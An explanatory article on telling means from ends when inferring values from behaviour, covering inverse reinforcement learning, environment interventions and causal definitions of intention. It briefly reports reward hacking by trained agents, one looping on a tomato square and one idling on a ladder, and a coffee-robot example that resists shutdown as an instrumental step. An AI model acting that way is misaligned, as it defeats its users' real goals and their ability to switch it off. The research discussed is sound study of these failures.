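# Changing the environment to test whether a pursuit is valued for itself

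## Why does watching someone not show whether they want a thing for itself?

People want some things for their own sake, as ends or terminal goals, and others only for what they lead to, as means or instrumental goals. Playing the piano is an end for someone who plays for the pleasure of playing, and a means for someone who plays only for the fee. A listener may be unable to tell from the performance which kind of pianist is playing.

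This is a problem for anyone who tries to infer values from behaviour, whether a psychologist watching a mouse in a maze or an engineer building a machine that should serve its user's wishes. One remedy is to change the circumstances and watch again. If both pianists are paid the fee whether or not they play, the one who wanted only the money no longer has a reason to play. An experimenter can also block the route that a pursuit usually takes, or make an intermediate step useless. In each case, the experimenter checks whether the pursuit continues after its supposed purpose has gone.

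Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) give an example in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. Alice has an AI assistant that learns her likes and dislikes by watching what she chooses. Offered ice cream or vegetables, she takes the vegetables. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may strongly dislike them but think they are better for her health. If she enjoys them, the assistant should cook them more often. If she is choosing them for her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream. If the assistant wrongly concludes from her choices that she enjoys vegetables, it could serve them every night even though she dislikes them.

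Let A be an activity, X what it produces, and G a further end that X may serve. For example, Alice cooks vegetables (A), which gives her a vegetable dinner (X), which may keep her healthy (G). She might value any of the three for itself.

### Reward and value

Alice is the demonstrator, the person, animal or system whose behaviour is the evidence. The assistant is the learner, the system or researcher trying to infer what the demonstrator values. At each moment Alice is in some state (what is in the kitchen, how healthy she is) and takes an action. The dynamics are the rules by which actions lead from one state to the next. States, actions and dynamics make up the environment. Alice's policy is her rule for picking an action in each state, and it may be partly random.

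A reward function describes numerically how much the demonstrator values each state or action in itself, not the prizes or wages she receives. If Alice enjoys the taste of vegetables, eating them has a positive reward for her, and if she hates the taste, the reward is negative. The value of a state is the reward she can expect from that state onward. For someone with toothache, sitting in a dentist's chair has a low reward but a high value, because the treatment relieves the pain.

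The textbook by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, gives the standard equation connecting the two, here in slightly simpler notation:

V(s) = max over actions a of [ R(s, a) + γ · E V(s′) ]

R(s, a) is the immediate reward for taking action a in state s. The next state is s′, and E is the average over the states that might come next. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value of a state, V(s), is therefore the immediate reward from the best available action plus the discounted average value of the states it might lead to. The appeal of vegetables to Alice is part of R if she wants them as an end, but comes entirely from V(s′) if they are purely a means.

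Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced, is the attempt to infer the reward function from behaviour. This is difficult because Alice's behaviour depends on the whole sum in the brackets, and the reward is only one of its terms.

### Why longer watching does not help

*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) models how people choose between two short stretches of events. The model scores each stretch by the rewards within it plus the person's estimate of how valuable its end state is. In the paper's chess example, a player whose only goal is to win will often prefer lines of play that capture the opponent's queen, so a learner watching those choices could easily conclude that the player likes capturing queens.

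Some invented numbers show how complete the ambiguity can be. Suppose the two readings of Alice look like this:

| Reading | Dinner | Reward now | Anticipated reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She likes the taste | Vegetables | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| She likes the taste | Ice cream | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| She wants to be healthy | Vegetables | −1 | 4 | 3 |
| She wants to be healthy | Ice cream | 1 | 0 | 1 |

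People are not perfectly consistent, so the model converts the gap between two totals into a probability, using the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−gap)). The gap is 2 on both readings, so the probability of choosing vegetables is about 88% on both. Ten years of watching will give an assistant a very precise estimate of that probability, but no evidence about which reading is correct.

The numbers were chosen to match exactly, but the problem does not depend on that choice. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that infinitely many reward functions may fit any behaviour observed in one fixed environment. Some of the differences among them are harmless. For example, doubling every reward, or adding the same constant to each, never changes what anyone does. A reward function is identifiable if the available observations could single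 it out, apart from such harmless differences. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) concludes that behaviour in a single environment, with no further assumptions, cannot do this. One can shift reward between a state and the states that lead to it without changing the behaviour, so the behaviour does not show which states are valued for themselves and which only as means.

The demonstrator may also be wrong about the reward a choice will bring. Alice may eat vegetables because she thinks they are good for her, even if they are not. Marklund and Van Roy describe a person directing a robot on a grid towards a treasure on the right. The person mistakenly believes that a robot leaving by the left edge will reappear on the right, and so prefers it to go left. A learner that knows the grid does not wrap around, and assumes the person knows this too, will infer that the person values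 the left edge for itself.

A common method of training AI systems from human preferences, popularised by Christiano and colleagues in 2017, assumes that people judge a stretch of behaviour only by the rewards inside it, not by what they expect to follow. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people do look ahead, the method can learn the wrong function. Suppose the learner sees comparisons between single steps from the same starting state, with enough different pairs to link all the states together. As the data grow without limit, the reward function it learns approaches the value function plus a constant instead of the true reward function.

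### What a small mistake can cost

Giving a machine some credit for the steps towards a goal can matter, because the machine may not go about the task as a person would, one step after another. Marklund and colleagues consider the hypothesis that it will, and construct an environment in which that hypothesis fails badly.

The environment has three states: a common state with reward 0, an instrumental goal with reward −1, and a terminal goal with reward M, a large number. The agent can move or stay. A move from the common state reaches the instrumental goal with only a small probability ε, so the agent usually spends a long time in the common state. A move from the instrumental goal leads straight to the terminal goal, and from there the agent returns to the common state. The best policy is always to move, because M outweighs the −1 in each cycle. This policy earns ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε) per step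 on average.

With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, that comes to about 0.97. Now suppose a proxy reward function matches the true one except that it assigns the instrumental goal a reward of M/20, which is 5. Under this proxy, an agent that stays at the instrumental goal collects 5 per step, while one that keeps going round collects only about 1.03 because it spends most of its time waiting. An agent that maximises the proxy therefore stays at the instrumental goal for ever, and its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest any policy can achieve.

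The general theorem covers proxies that mix the true reward function with the value function. However small the value function's share is, a large enough M and a small enough ε produce the same outcome, as long as the share stays above some fixed minimum. With the numbers above, a share of just over 2% is enough. If the learner has used the common training method on single-step comparisons, and so has mistaken the value function for the reward function, an M slightly above 1 is enough when ε is small.

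This result comes from one toy environment, and Marklund and colleagues concede that their definition of conflation is probably too strict for real cases. They expect conflation to be dangerous when the agent cannot return often to the high-reward state and can linger in a state that has high value but gives less reward than average. Mistaking the means for the end may do little harm when an agent can reach the end as often as it likes. Their closest real case is an agent that Ibarz and colleagues trained in 2018 to play the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge with a learned reward function. The agent has to cross a ladder to get a key and finish the level, which ends the game, but it climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

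*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports a similar failure in a simulated garden, where the true reward came from watering each tomato once. In many of the human-style comparisons used for training, the better run had visited more tomatoes. After 1,800 comparisons, the system had learned to reward every entry into a tomato square, and the agent looped in a single one. Performance sometimes recovered as more comparisons came in, so the amount of data mattered somewhat. But to learn the difference between visiting a tomato square and watering a new tomato, the system needed a comparison in which the agent did the first without the second.

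### Watching, changing and asking

Everything Alice has done so far is an ordinary demonstration, meaning behaviour in the unchanged environment. The learner could also use interventional demonstrations, which are behaviour it observes after someone has changed the environment, or counterfactual queries, which are questions about what the demonstrator would do if the environment were different.

The word "intervention" comes from causal reasoning, where it means setting a factor from outside instead of waiting to see how it turns out. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) describes the hierarchy associated with the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which separates seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing and doing can lead to different conclusions. For example, people who have just taken aspirin are more likely than others to have a headache, because the headache is why they took it. Someone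 who only looked at the figures might conclude that aspirin causes headaches. Assigning aspirin by coin toss breaks the link between having a headache and getting the drug, so the drug must have caused any difference that remains. In Pearl's notation, P(y | x) is the probability of y among cases where x happened to occur, and P(y | do(x)) is its probability when somebody makes x occur.

Suppose a pill gave Alice the full health benefit of vegetables whatever she ate. If she decided when to take it, she might take it on evenings when she felt ill or had been reading about diet, which would make her choice of dinner hard to interpret. The assistant can avoid this problem by giving her the pill on randomly chosen evenings. On those evenings, both dinners carry an anticipated reward of 4. If Alice likes the taste of vegetables, the totals are 7 for vegetables and 5 for ice cream, and she still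 chooses vegetables 88% of the time. If she was eating them for her health, the totals are 3 and 5, and she chooses them about 12% of the time. A few weeks of dinners would be enough to distinguish these two explanations, even though ten years of ordinary watching could not.

The calculation assumes that the pill changes the dynamics but not Alice's reward function, and that she believes the pill works. If she suspects it is fake, she will keep eating vegetables for her health, and the assistant will conclude that she loves them. The proofs in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) similarly assume that the reward stays fixed while the dynamics differ, and that the demonstrator adapts. Under those assumptions, an environment that changes by itself over time can also serve as the test, if it varies enough.

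Changing the environment can show whether a demonstrator values something and how much. Amin and Singh imagine an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest path to a square x, sometimes passing through another square, y. An observer of the original maze can't tell whether y means nothing to the agent or is a lesser attraction on the route. When the experimenter moves the walls, the agent's new path shows that y is rewarding in its own right. Another arrangement of walls shows that the agent prefers y once x is at least 11 steps away and y no more than 4, so the experimenter can begin to compare the sizes of the two rewards.

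In a counterfactual query, the assistant asks Alice what she would eat if her health were taken care of, without giving her a pill or adding walls. She can answer in a minute, but her answer is her opinion of what she would do. Pearl uses "counterfactual" more narrowly, for what would have happened in a particular case given what did happen, such as whether Alice would have eaten ice cream last Tuesday if she had had the pill. A question about next Tuesday asks her to predict the result of an intervention. The broader usage covers both questions, because both give the learner Alice's words rather than her behaviour.

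Some queries call for a choice instead of a prediction. Marklund and Van Roy prove that, under two assumptions about the chooser, preferences between short sequences of events are enough to recover the reward function, even when the chooser has false beliefs about the environment. Nobody has to change the environment to ask for these preferences, but the theorem uses preferences over all possible sequences, including ones that the actual dynamics would never produce. When two sequences end in the same state, the anticipated part of their scores cancels, leaving only the reward along the way. For Alice, the useful comparison is between an evening of vegetables and an evening of ice cream that leaves her just as healthy, which is an option she has never had in her kitchen.

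## Which changes to the environment separate a means from an end?

Alice's pill gave her the health benefit of vegetables whatever she ate, so only her tastes could decide between the two dinners. The assistant could instead have put a plate of vegetables in front of her before asking what she wanted to eat, or found a vegetable with no nutritional value. These three changes look similar but test different things, and a learner that picks the wrong one can draw the wrong conclusion from a clear result.

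A longer chain makes the differences easier to see. Rosa gardens (A), her garden produces pumpkins (X), and the pumpkins feed her (G). She may garden only to eat, or because she enjoys the digging, or because she likes having pumpkins on the windowsill, whether or not she eats them. Suppose for now that exactly one of A, X and G is an end for her, and that gardening is a slight effort unless she enjoys it.

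### Five changes to one chain

Free supply of X tests whether A matters to someone beyond X. For example, a neighbour might leave pumpkins (X) on Rosa's doorstep every morning, whether or not she has gardened (A). If Rosa then stops gardening, she was gardening to get pumpkins. If she carries on, gardening gives her something that the delivered pumpkins do not.

When Rosa stops gardening after the pumpkins are delivered, the learner knows that she wanted pumpkins but not why. She can eat them or put them on the windowsill, and the delivery leaves her no reason to garden in either case. The result therefore cannot show whether X is an end.

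The size of the supply matters too. If Rosa wants ten pumpkins and the neighbour brings five, she has a reason to grow the other five, and the learner may mistake this for a love of gardening. Having the neighbour top up her store to the same level every day is safer, because gardening then makes no difference to how many pumpkins she has.

To test the free supply of G, we can replace the neighbour with a canteen that gives Rosa all her meals, as the pill gave Alice her health. If Rosa stops gardening, she was doing it for the food. If she continues, she values either the gardening or the pumpkins apart from the food, but this change alone cannot show which.

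Suppose an inspector finds that the soil is contaminated. The pumpkins grow as well as ever, but nobody can eat them, so the link from X to G is cut. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) cut the same kind of link in a small grid world by removing a door, which left its key useless. As with the canteen, we would expect Rosa to stop if she wanted only food, and to continue if she wanted pumpkins or enjoyed the gardening.

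With the canteen open, Rosa has plenty to eat. With contaminated soil, she has to find food somewhere else, and she may give up gardening that she enjoys because she needs the hours to earn money to buy food. Stopping after the soil inspection is therefore weaker evidence that she gardened only for food than stopping after the canteen opens. Continuing after the inspection is stronger evidence that she values gardening for itself, because she has a pressing reason to spend her time elsewhere.

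Blocking the usual route works differently, because Rosa has to stop gardening no matter what she wants, so the learner has to watch what she does instead. Suppose the council locks the garden and a shop next door sells ready meals, which gives her a route to G that bypasses X. If she buys the meals and looks for nothing else, she wanted food. If she goes looking for whole pumpkins, she wanted pumpkins. If she rents another plot across town, she wanted to garden, or she wanted pumpkins and could find none for sale. The distance she is willing to travel is a rough measure of how much she wants the thing she travels for, much as Amin and Singh used the lengths of two routes through a maze to compare two rewards.

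The last change leaves everything outside Rosa as it is and takes away her appetite, say with a very large lunch every day, so she no longer wants G. If she stops gardening, she was doing it for food. If she keeps going, she may like gardening or pumpkins, or she may be gardening out of habit.

Psychologists who study animals routinely use two of these changes, and *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes the standard versions. In contingency degradation, the experimenter delivers food whether or not the animal presses a lever. In devaluation, the experimenter makes the food unattractive, for example by letting the animal eat as much as it likes before the test.

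Taking away Rosa's appetite with a large lunch seems to change the reward function, which the usual proofs hold fixed. The neighbour, the canteen, the inspector and the council change only the dynamics and leave her likes and dislikes alone. One way to keep the reward function fixed is to count hunger as part of the state. Eating then has a high reward when Rosa is hungry and a low one when she is full, and lunch moves her from hungry to full.

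If only one thing is an end for Rosa, the predictions are these:

| Change | Gardening is the end | Having pumpkins is the end | Food is the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free pumpkins | Continues | Stops | Stops |
| Free meals | Continues | Continues | Stops |
| Inedible pumpkins | Continues | Continues | Stops |
| Locked garden, ready meals on sale | Looks for another plot | Looks for pumpkins | Buys meals |
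| No appetite | Continues | Continues | Stops |

Algebra gives the same pattern. Let a be the reward of gardening itself, minus the effort, x the reward of having pumpkins, and g the reward of eating. On an ordinary day, gardening beats resting by a + x + g. When the neighbour delivers pumpkins, Rosa gets x and g either way, so the advantage of gardening falls to a. When the canteen feeds her, she gets g either way but x only if she gardens, so the advantage is a + x. The difference between these two results is x, so the learner needs both changes to find it.

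The algebra also allows Rosa to have more than one end. With a = 1, x = 0 and g = 3, food is most of her reason to garden before the deliveries start, but she still has a reason to continue afterwards. Under the logistic rule that turned Alice's preferences into probabilities, she would go from gardening on about 98% of days to about 73%. A learner that records only whether she continues, and not how often, will miss that food was part of her reason.

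### Guaranteeing an outcome

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, build a definition of intention on the same idea as free supply. An agent intended to cause an outcome with its action if guaranteeing that some other action would also cause the outcome would make that other action just as good. In symbols, the agent did a, intending the outcome o, if there is an alternative a′ for which

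U(a) ≤ U(a′, with o guaranteed)

where U is the total reward the agent expects. The neighbour who tops up Rosa's store guarantees her pumpkins even if she rests. If resting is now at least as good as gardening, she was gardening with the intention of getting pumpkins.

The definition identifies side effects well. In one of the paper's examples, a man burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys somebody else's car. If the insurer were going to pay anyway, he would have no reason to light the fire, so he intended to get the money. He would still light it if the car were going to burn anyway, so destroying the car was a side effect.

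The test does not tell means from ends, as the paper's coffee robot shows. To fetch a coffee, the robot has to get beans, operate an espresso machine and resist any attempt to switch it off before it has finished. Suppose, with invented numbers, that delivering the coffee earns a reward of 10 and each of the three steps subtracts 1, so the whole plan is worth 7. If someone has already put beans beside the machine, a plan that skips getting them is worth 8, so the robot intended to get the beans. If someone guarantees that nobody will switch the robot off, a plan that skips resisting is also worth 8. If someone else brings the coffee, the robot can do nothing and collect 10. The beans, the resistance and the coffee all pass the test, though only the coffee is an end. The noise of the machine fails, because guaranteeing the noise would not increase the reward for doing nothing.

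Ward and colleagues wanted this result. They took from Hal Ashton's earlier work on definitions of intent for algorithms the requirement that whoever intends a result also intends the steps it needs. The instrumental control incentive, a related idea from *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021), has the same feature. An agent has this incentive if it would use its decision to control some variable, which must be both possible and useful to control. Ward and colleagues prove that intention and this incentive both require a path of arrows in a causal diagram from the decision, through the variable, to the agent's utility. Both the beans and the coffee lie on such a path.

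A learner can learn more from guaranteeing an outcome if it looks at what the demonstrator goes on doing, instead of recording only a pass or fail for each outcome. With beans guaranteed, the robot still operates the machine, so it wants something that beans alone do not provide. It gives up the whole plan when coffee is guaranteed. If it had kept collecting beans after the coffee arrived, the learner would have had reason to think it valued the beans for themselves.

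Guaranteeing one outcome at a time can also hide a real reason. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018), whose account Ward and colleagues revised, starts from the rough idea that an agent intends an outcome if it would not have acted had the action made no difference to that outcome. In one of its counterexamples, a man takes a job that pays $1,000, worth 5 units to him, and impresses his girlfriend, worth 3. Working subtracts 1, so the job is worth 7, and staying at home is worth nothing. If he were sure of the money anyway, staying at home would be worth 5, and if he were sure of impressing his girlfriend anyway, it would be worth 3. He would still take the job in either case, so neither outcome seems to be his reason. But if he were sure of both, staying at home would be worth 8, and he would stay there.

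Their solution, which Ward and colleagues make more precise, is to look for the smallest set of outcomes that would together make the alternative as good. The learner needs to take the same care with Rosa. If she gardens for both the food and the company of the other gardeners, she may keep gardening when given only free food or only a free social club, and the learner may wrongly conclude that she gardens for its own sake.

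In the job example, the man could also have taken another job that pays the same $1,000 and pleases his parents but doesn't impress his girlfriend. Pleasing his parents is worth 2 units to him, which brings that job's total to 6. He would have had the money either way, so his only reason for choosing his job over this one is to impress his girlfriend. What a learner can infer from a guarantee therefore depends on what the demonstrator would otherwise do. A learner that offers Rosa free pumpkins needs to know whether she would otherwise rest or go to work on a pumpkin farm.

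Ward and colleagues also turn their definition into a test that doesn't require knowing the agent's rewards. The experimenter fixes an outcome and watches whether the agent's policy changes. They prove that this test agrees with the definition if the agent finds the best policy after any change and switches only when it strictly gains by switching. The experimenter must also change the outcome without changing the agent's other beliefs or desires, which can be hard. For example, Rosa may find the neighbour's deliveries humiliating and garden harder so that she doesn't need them.

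### Cutting the link, then changing how X comes about

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives a test that separates means from ends. To find out whether X is an end, the experimenter first stops X from affecting anything else. The experimenter then changes how X comes about and checks whether the demonstrator's policy still responds to that change. If it does, the demonstrator cares about X apart from its effects.

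In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of a row of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and slips to the other side with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. A mouse that chooses right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and a mouse that chooses left gets it with probability 0.30, so a hungry mouse goes right.

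If the ice changes so that the mouse slips to the opposite side three times out of four, choosing left becomes the better option, again by 0.70 to 0.30, and a mouse that has learnt about the new ice will switch. The switch shows that the mouse cares where it ends up, but not whether it likes the right-hand square itself or only wants the cheese that is usually there.

To find out, the experimenter makes cheese equally likely on either side. A mouse that wants only cheese then has no reason to adjust when the ice changes, but one that likes the right-hand square for itself will keep adjusting, choosing right on the ordinary ice and left on the reversed ice.

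The second step separates X from A. When the inspector condemned Rosa's soil, her persistence showed that she valued either the gardening or the pumpkins. Suppose a new wall then shades the pumpkin bed, so that pumpkins will grow only at the other end of the garden. If Rosa moves there, she is doing it for the pumpkins, but if she keeps gardening in the shade, she probably values the gardening itself.

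Supplying X for free is another way to change how X comes about, and it is more informative after the cut. While the pumpkins are edible, Rosa might stop gardening when the neighbour delivers them because she wanted food or because she wanted pumpkins to look at. Once the pumpkins are inedible, food can't be the reason she stops. In the letters used earlier, the advantage of gardening is a + x when the pumpkins are inedible, and just a if the neighbour delivers inedible pumpkins as well. If Rosa continues after the soil inspection and stops when the deliveries begin, she wants to have pumpkins for themselves.

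In the complete procedure, the experimenter also stops the demonstrator's choice from affecting anything, and the response to X should then disappear. If the response remains, the behaviour was not changing for the sake of its consequences. Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure finds the correct ends, assuming, among other things, that the experimenter can make every change it calls for, that agents always choose optimally, and that they never switch between equally good options for no reason. Real mice do wander for no reason, so an experimenter has to compare how often the mouse chooses each side instead of waiting for a complete switch.

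The result also depends on which variables the experimenter includes. If the real end is left out, its causes look like ends. For example, if the mouse's diagram omits the cheese, it shows no effects of the mouse's position that the experimenter could cut. The mouse still responds to changes in the ice, so the procedure labels its position an end. Similarly, a learner that knows about Rosa's gardening and her pumpkins, but has never seen her eat, will conclude that she values pumpkins for themselves.

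People seem to make a similar inference when watching others. Schachner and Carey (2013), in *Reasoning about ‘irrational’ actions*, found that when observers cannot explain someone's intentional movements, they see the movements themselves as the goal. This is often sensible, since a person spinning in circles in an empty room may well be dancing. But an observer who has thought of too few explanations will mistake some means for ends.

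### What the demonstrator has to know

These tests work only if the demonstrator knows about the change and can act on it. Suppose the neighbour leaves the pumpkins at the back door, but Rosa uses only the front and never sees them. She will keep gardening even if she does it only to get pumpkins, so a learner can't tell her from someone who loves gardening.

Kenton and colleagues build this condition into their definitions by distinguishing two kinds of change. An experimenter makes a pre-policy change before the agent settles on its policy, and a post-policy change afterwards. Only pre-policy changes can show what the agent is after, because the agent can take them into account when settling on its policy. It can't adapt to a post-policy change, even if its behaviour has stopped making sense.

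An experimenter can't tell a mouse that the ice has changed, so they have to put the mouse back in the middle square many times, with the new ice in place every time, and measure its choices once they have settled down. Changing the ice for a single trial would be a post-policy change, because the mouse would learn of it too late to choose differently. This is easier with people, because the experimenter can usually just tell them about the change, provided they believe it.

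Some systems cannot adapt to a changed environment. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold. This doesn't show that the thermostat values running the heater for its own sake. But its designer would have built it differently for a heater that cools, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. They treat most systems that learn by trial and error in the same way. Once training has finished and the policy is frozen, the system usually cannot respond to new consequences, although retraining it in the changed environment would produce a different policy. If a frozen system keeps behaving the same way after its environment changes, this is therefore little evidence of what the training was directed at.

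A demonstrator may need to do more than see a change happen to know about it, particularly when the change is to what the demonstrator wants. *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* (Burton and Balleine, 2022) reviews experiments in which hungry rats learnt to press a lever for food. When the experimenters then fed the rats well, the rats pressed less only after they had eaten the food they had pressed for while not hungry.

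The same holds when a change makes an outcome more attractive. Hungry rats learnt that one of two actions, pressing a lever or pulling a chain, produced food pellets and the other produced sugar solution. The experimenters then made the rats thirsty, which should have made the sugar solution more attractive than the pellets. The rats worked harder for it only if they had already drunk it while thirsty. Without that experience, their behaviour would not have changed, and an experimenter might have wrongly concluded that they were not working for the sugar solution. In tests that make G unwanted, the demonstrator must likewise have had a chance to find out that it no longer wants G.

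The demonstrator also has to believe that the change will last. Pumpkins take months to grow, so if the canteen is open only for a week, or if Rosa suspects that it will close before winter, she has good reason to keep weeding even if she only wants food. A learner that treats each day's gardening as a choice about that day's food will mistake her planning for enjoyment of gardening.

A mistaken belief about cause and effect can be as misleading as a missed delivery. Ward and colleagues describe a man who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, loses control of the car because he is nervous, and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. He wanted his uncle dead and caused the death, but he did not intend to cause it in that way, because he didn't know who the pedestrian was. To interpret a test correctly, the experimenter needs to know both the actual situation and what the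 demonstrator believes about it.

### A worked example

So far the table of predictions has treated free meals and inedible pumpkins as equivalent. They lead to different predictions if Rosa values the achievement of feeding herself from her own garden, because her end then combines the food with the way she got it. Adding a, x and g no longer works, since the food's reward depends on who grew it.

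For simplicity, suppose that a day's gardening produces that day's food, that Rosa has no food on days she rests, and that she knows about every change. There are three hypotheses about her end. If it is food, eating is worth 3 and gardening is worth −1. If it is gardening, gardening is worth 2 and food is worth nothing. If it is food she grew herself, eating that food is worth 3, gardening is worth −1, and other food is worth nothing. The table gives the advantage of gardening over resting, with the probability that she gardens in brackets.

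| Her end | Ordinary day | Free food | Inedible crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 2 (88%) | −1 (27%) | −1 (27%) |
| Gardening | 2 (88%) | 2 (88%) | 2 (88%) |
| Own-grown food | 2 (88%) | 2 (88%) | −1 (27%) |

For example, if food is her end and a canteen supplies it, gardening brings 3 − 1 = 2 and resting brings 3, a difference of −1. If her end is food she has grown herself, the canteen's food has no value to her, so gardening still brings 2 and resting brings 0. When the crop is inedible, gardening brings −1 under either hypothesis, because it produces nothing she wants.

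The probabilities come from the same logistic rule as Alice's. Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that economists and machine-learning researchers developed this rule largely independently, both to infer preferences from choices. Rawat and Rust's version first divides the gap between the two totals by a noise scale, σ, which measures how inconsistent the choices are. The table uses σ = 1, as Alice's figures did.

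After each observation, the learner multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the observation's probabilities under each. On an ordinary day this ratio is 1 whether Rosa gardens or rests, so the odds don't change, just as they didn't during the years of watching Alice.

Now the canteen opens, and Rosa gardens anyway. The probability of this is 0.881 if gardening is her end and 0.269 if food is, a ratio of about 3.28. If we start with even odds between these two hypotheses, three such days bring the odds to 3.28³, or about 35 to 1, in favor of gardening, which is a probability of about 0.97. Someone who wanted only food would garden on all three days about 2% of the time.

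A single day of rest would have made it much less likely that gardening is her end. Resting on a free-food day has a probability of 0.731 if food is her end and 0.119 if gardening is, so it multiplies the odds in favour of food by about 6. Two days of gardening and one of rest would leave the probability that gardening is her end at only 0.64. A day of rest shifts the odds more than a day of gardening does because someone who enjoys gardening would rest less often than someone who wants only food would garden.

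The three days don't help the learner distinguish gardening from own-grown food, because both hypotheses give the same probabilities when food is free. If the learner gave all three hypotheses equal weight at the start, food now has a probability of about 0.01 and the other two have about 0.49 each. More free-food days would lower the probability of food and leave the other two equal.

The inedible crop can separate gardening from own-grown food as Rosa's end. If she gardens on three days when she knows she cannot eat the result, the probability that gardening is her end rises to about 0.97. If she rests on all three, the probability that own-grown food is her end is also about 0.97. The inedible crop alone would not have been enough for the learner, because the predictions for it are the same whether Rosa's end is food or own-grown food.

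These figures depend on how consistent Rosa is. With σ = 3 instead of 1, she would garden on only 66% of ordinary days, and three days of gardening despite free food would raise the probability of gardening over food from 0.5 to 0.80. The learner would need eight such days to reach 0.97.

They also depend on where the inconsistency comes from. In the economic models that Rawat and Rust describe, a person always chooses the best option, but influences that the observer cannot see, such as an aching back or a good mood, make the choices look random. The standard model assumes that these influences are independent from one choice to the next, given the circumstances the observer knows. The learner can multiply the ratios from separate days only if this assumption holds. If a warm spell brings Rosa outside on all three free-food days, those days give much less evidence than three independent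 tests would. The learner can reduce this risk by recording the weather, spreading the free-food days over several months, choosing them by coin toss as the assistant did with Alice's pill, and telling Rosa each morning which kind of day it is.

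## How many changed environments does a learner need?

Two changes were enough in Rosa's garden because the learner had only three hypotheses to choose between. A learner without such a list has to consider every possible reward function, and the number of changes it needs depends largely on how the demonstrator chooses. If the demonstrator always takes the best action, each choice shows only which option is better. If the choices are noisy in a known way, their frequencies also show how much better it is, and two environments can be enough.

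### What one environment rules out

Imagine a computer game with three rooms: an empty cellar, a key room and a treasure room. In each room, the player can stay or move on, from the cellar to the key room, from the key room to the treasure room, and from the treasure room back to the cellar. The player always heads for the treasure room and stays there.

Ng and Russell worked out which reward functions fit behaviour like this, and Amin and Singh restate their theorem. A policy π is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

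(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

R lists the reward of each state. P_a is a table with one row per state, giving the probability of each next state if the demonstrator takes action a. P_π is the same table for the actions the demonstrator takes, and I is the identity matrix. (I − γP_π)⁻¹R lists the value of each state under the policy. The inequality therefore requires the average value of the next state to be at least as high under the chosen action as under any other.

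Each inequality is linear in R, so the reward functions that satisfy them all form a region with flat sides. In the game, suppose γ is 0.9, each step in the cellar is worth 0 and each step in the treasure room is worth 1. The player leaves the key room for the treasure room, so a step in the key room is worth at most 1. The player also passes through the key room to reach the treasure room, so a step there is worth at least −9. Any value in this range fits, so the player may like the key room as much as the treasure room, feel nothing about it or hate it.

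### What no experiment can settle

Amin and Singh call two reward functions behaviourally equivalent if they make the same policies optimal in every possible environment. Multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, gives an equivalent function. Amin and Singh prove that no other change does when reward depends only on the state. The learner can therefore rescale any rewards that aren't all equal to run from 0 to 1 without losing anything that could affect behaviour. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states become 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

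Because of the free constant, a learner can establish by experiment that the player likes the key room more than the cellar, but not that the key room's reward is above zero. To claim that the player values the key room for itself, the learner has to assume that the empty cellar is neutral and compare the key room with it.

No observation in any environment can rule out a reward function that gives every state the same reward, because a player who doesn't care where they are may do anything, including walking straight to the treasure every time. Amin and Singh accept this and require the learner to find the right reward function only when the demonstrator prefers some states to others.

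### Searching by halves

Other environments can, however, narrow the range from −9 to 1. Amin and Singh first consider an experimenter with complete control, who can make any action lead to any state with any probability. Adding a music room to the game gives four states on which to illustrate their two-stage procedure. The true rewards in this example are 0 for the cellar, 0.2 for the key room, 0.6 for the music room and 1 for the treasure room.

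The experimenter first looks for the best and worst rooms. Doors now join the rooms in pairs, and the player can only stay or cross to the other room of the pair. In environment 1, the player prefers the key room to the cellar and the treasure room to the music room. Environment 2 pairs the two preferred rooms with each other and the two rejected rooms with each other. The player chooses treasure over key and music over cellar, so the treasure room is the best and the cellar the worst. Each environment halves the number of candidates for the best room and for the worst.

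The remaining environments measure the other two rooms against these extremes. The player can no longer leave the treasure room or the cellar. In the key room and the music room, the player can either stay for good or take a gamble, which leads to the treasure with probability p and otherwise to the cellar. The gamble is worth p per step, so a player who takes it values the present room at p or less, and one who stays values it at p or more. The experimenter sets p to the middle of the remaining range each time:

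| Environment | Key room: p | Choice | Remaining range | Music room: p | Choice | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | Gambles | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 | Stays | 0.5 to 1 |
| 4 | 0.25 | Gambles | 0 to 0.25 | 0.75 | Gambles | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.125 | Stays | 0.125 to 0.25 | 0.625 | Gambles | 0.5 to 0.625 |
| 6 | 0.1875 | Stays | 0.1875 to 0.25 | 0.5625 | Stays | 0.5625 to 0.625 |

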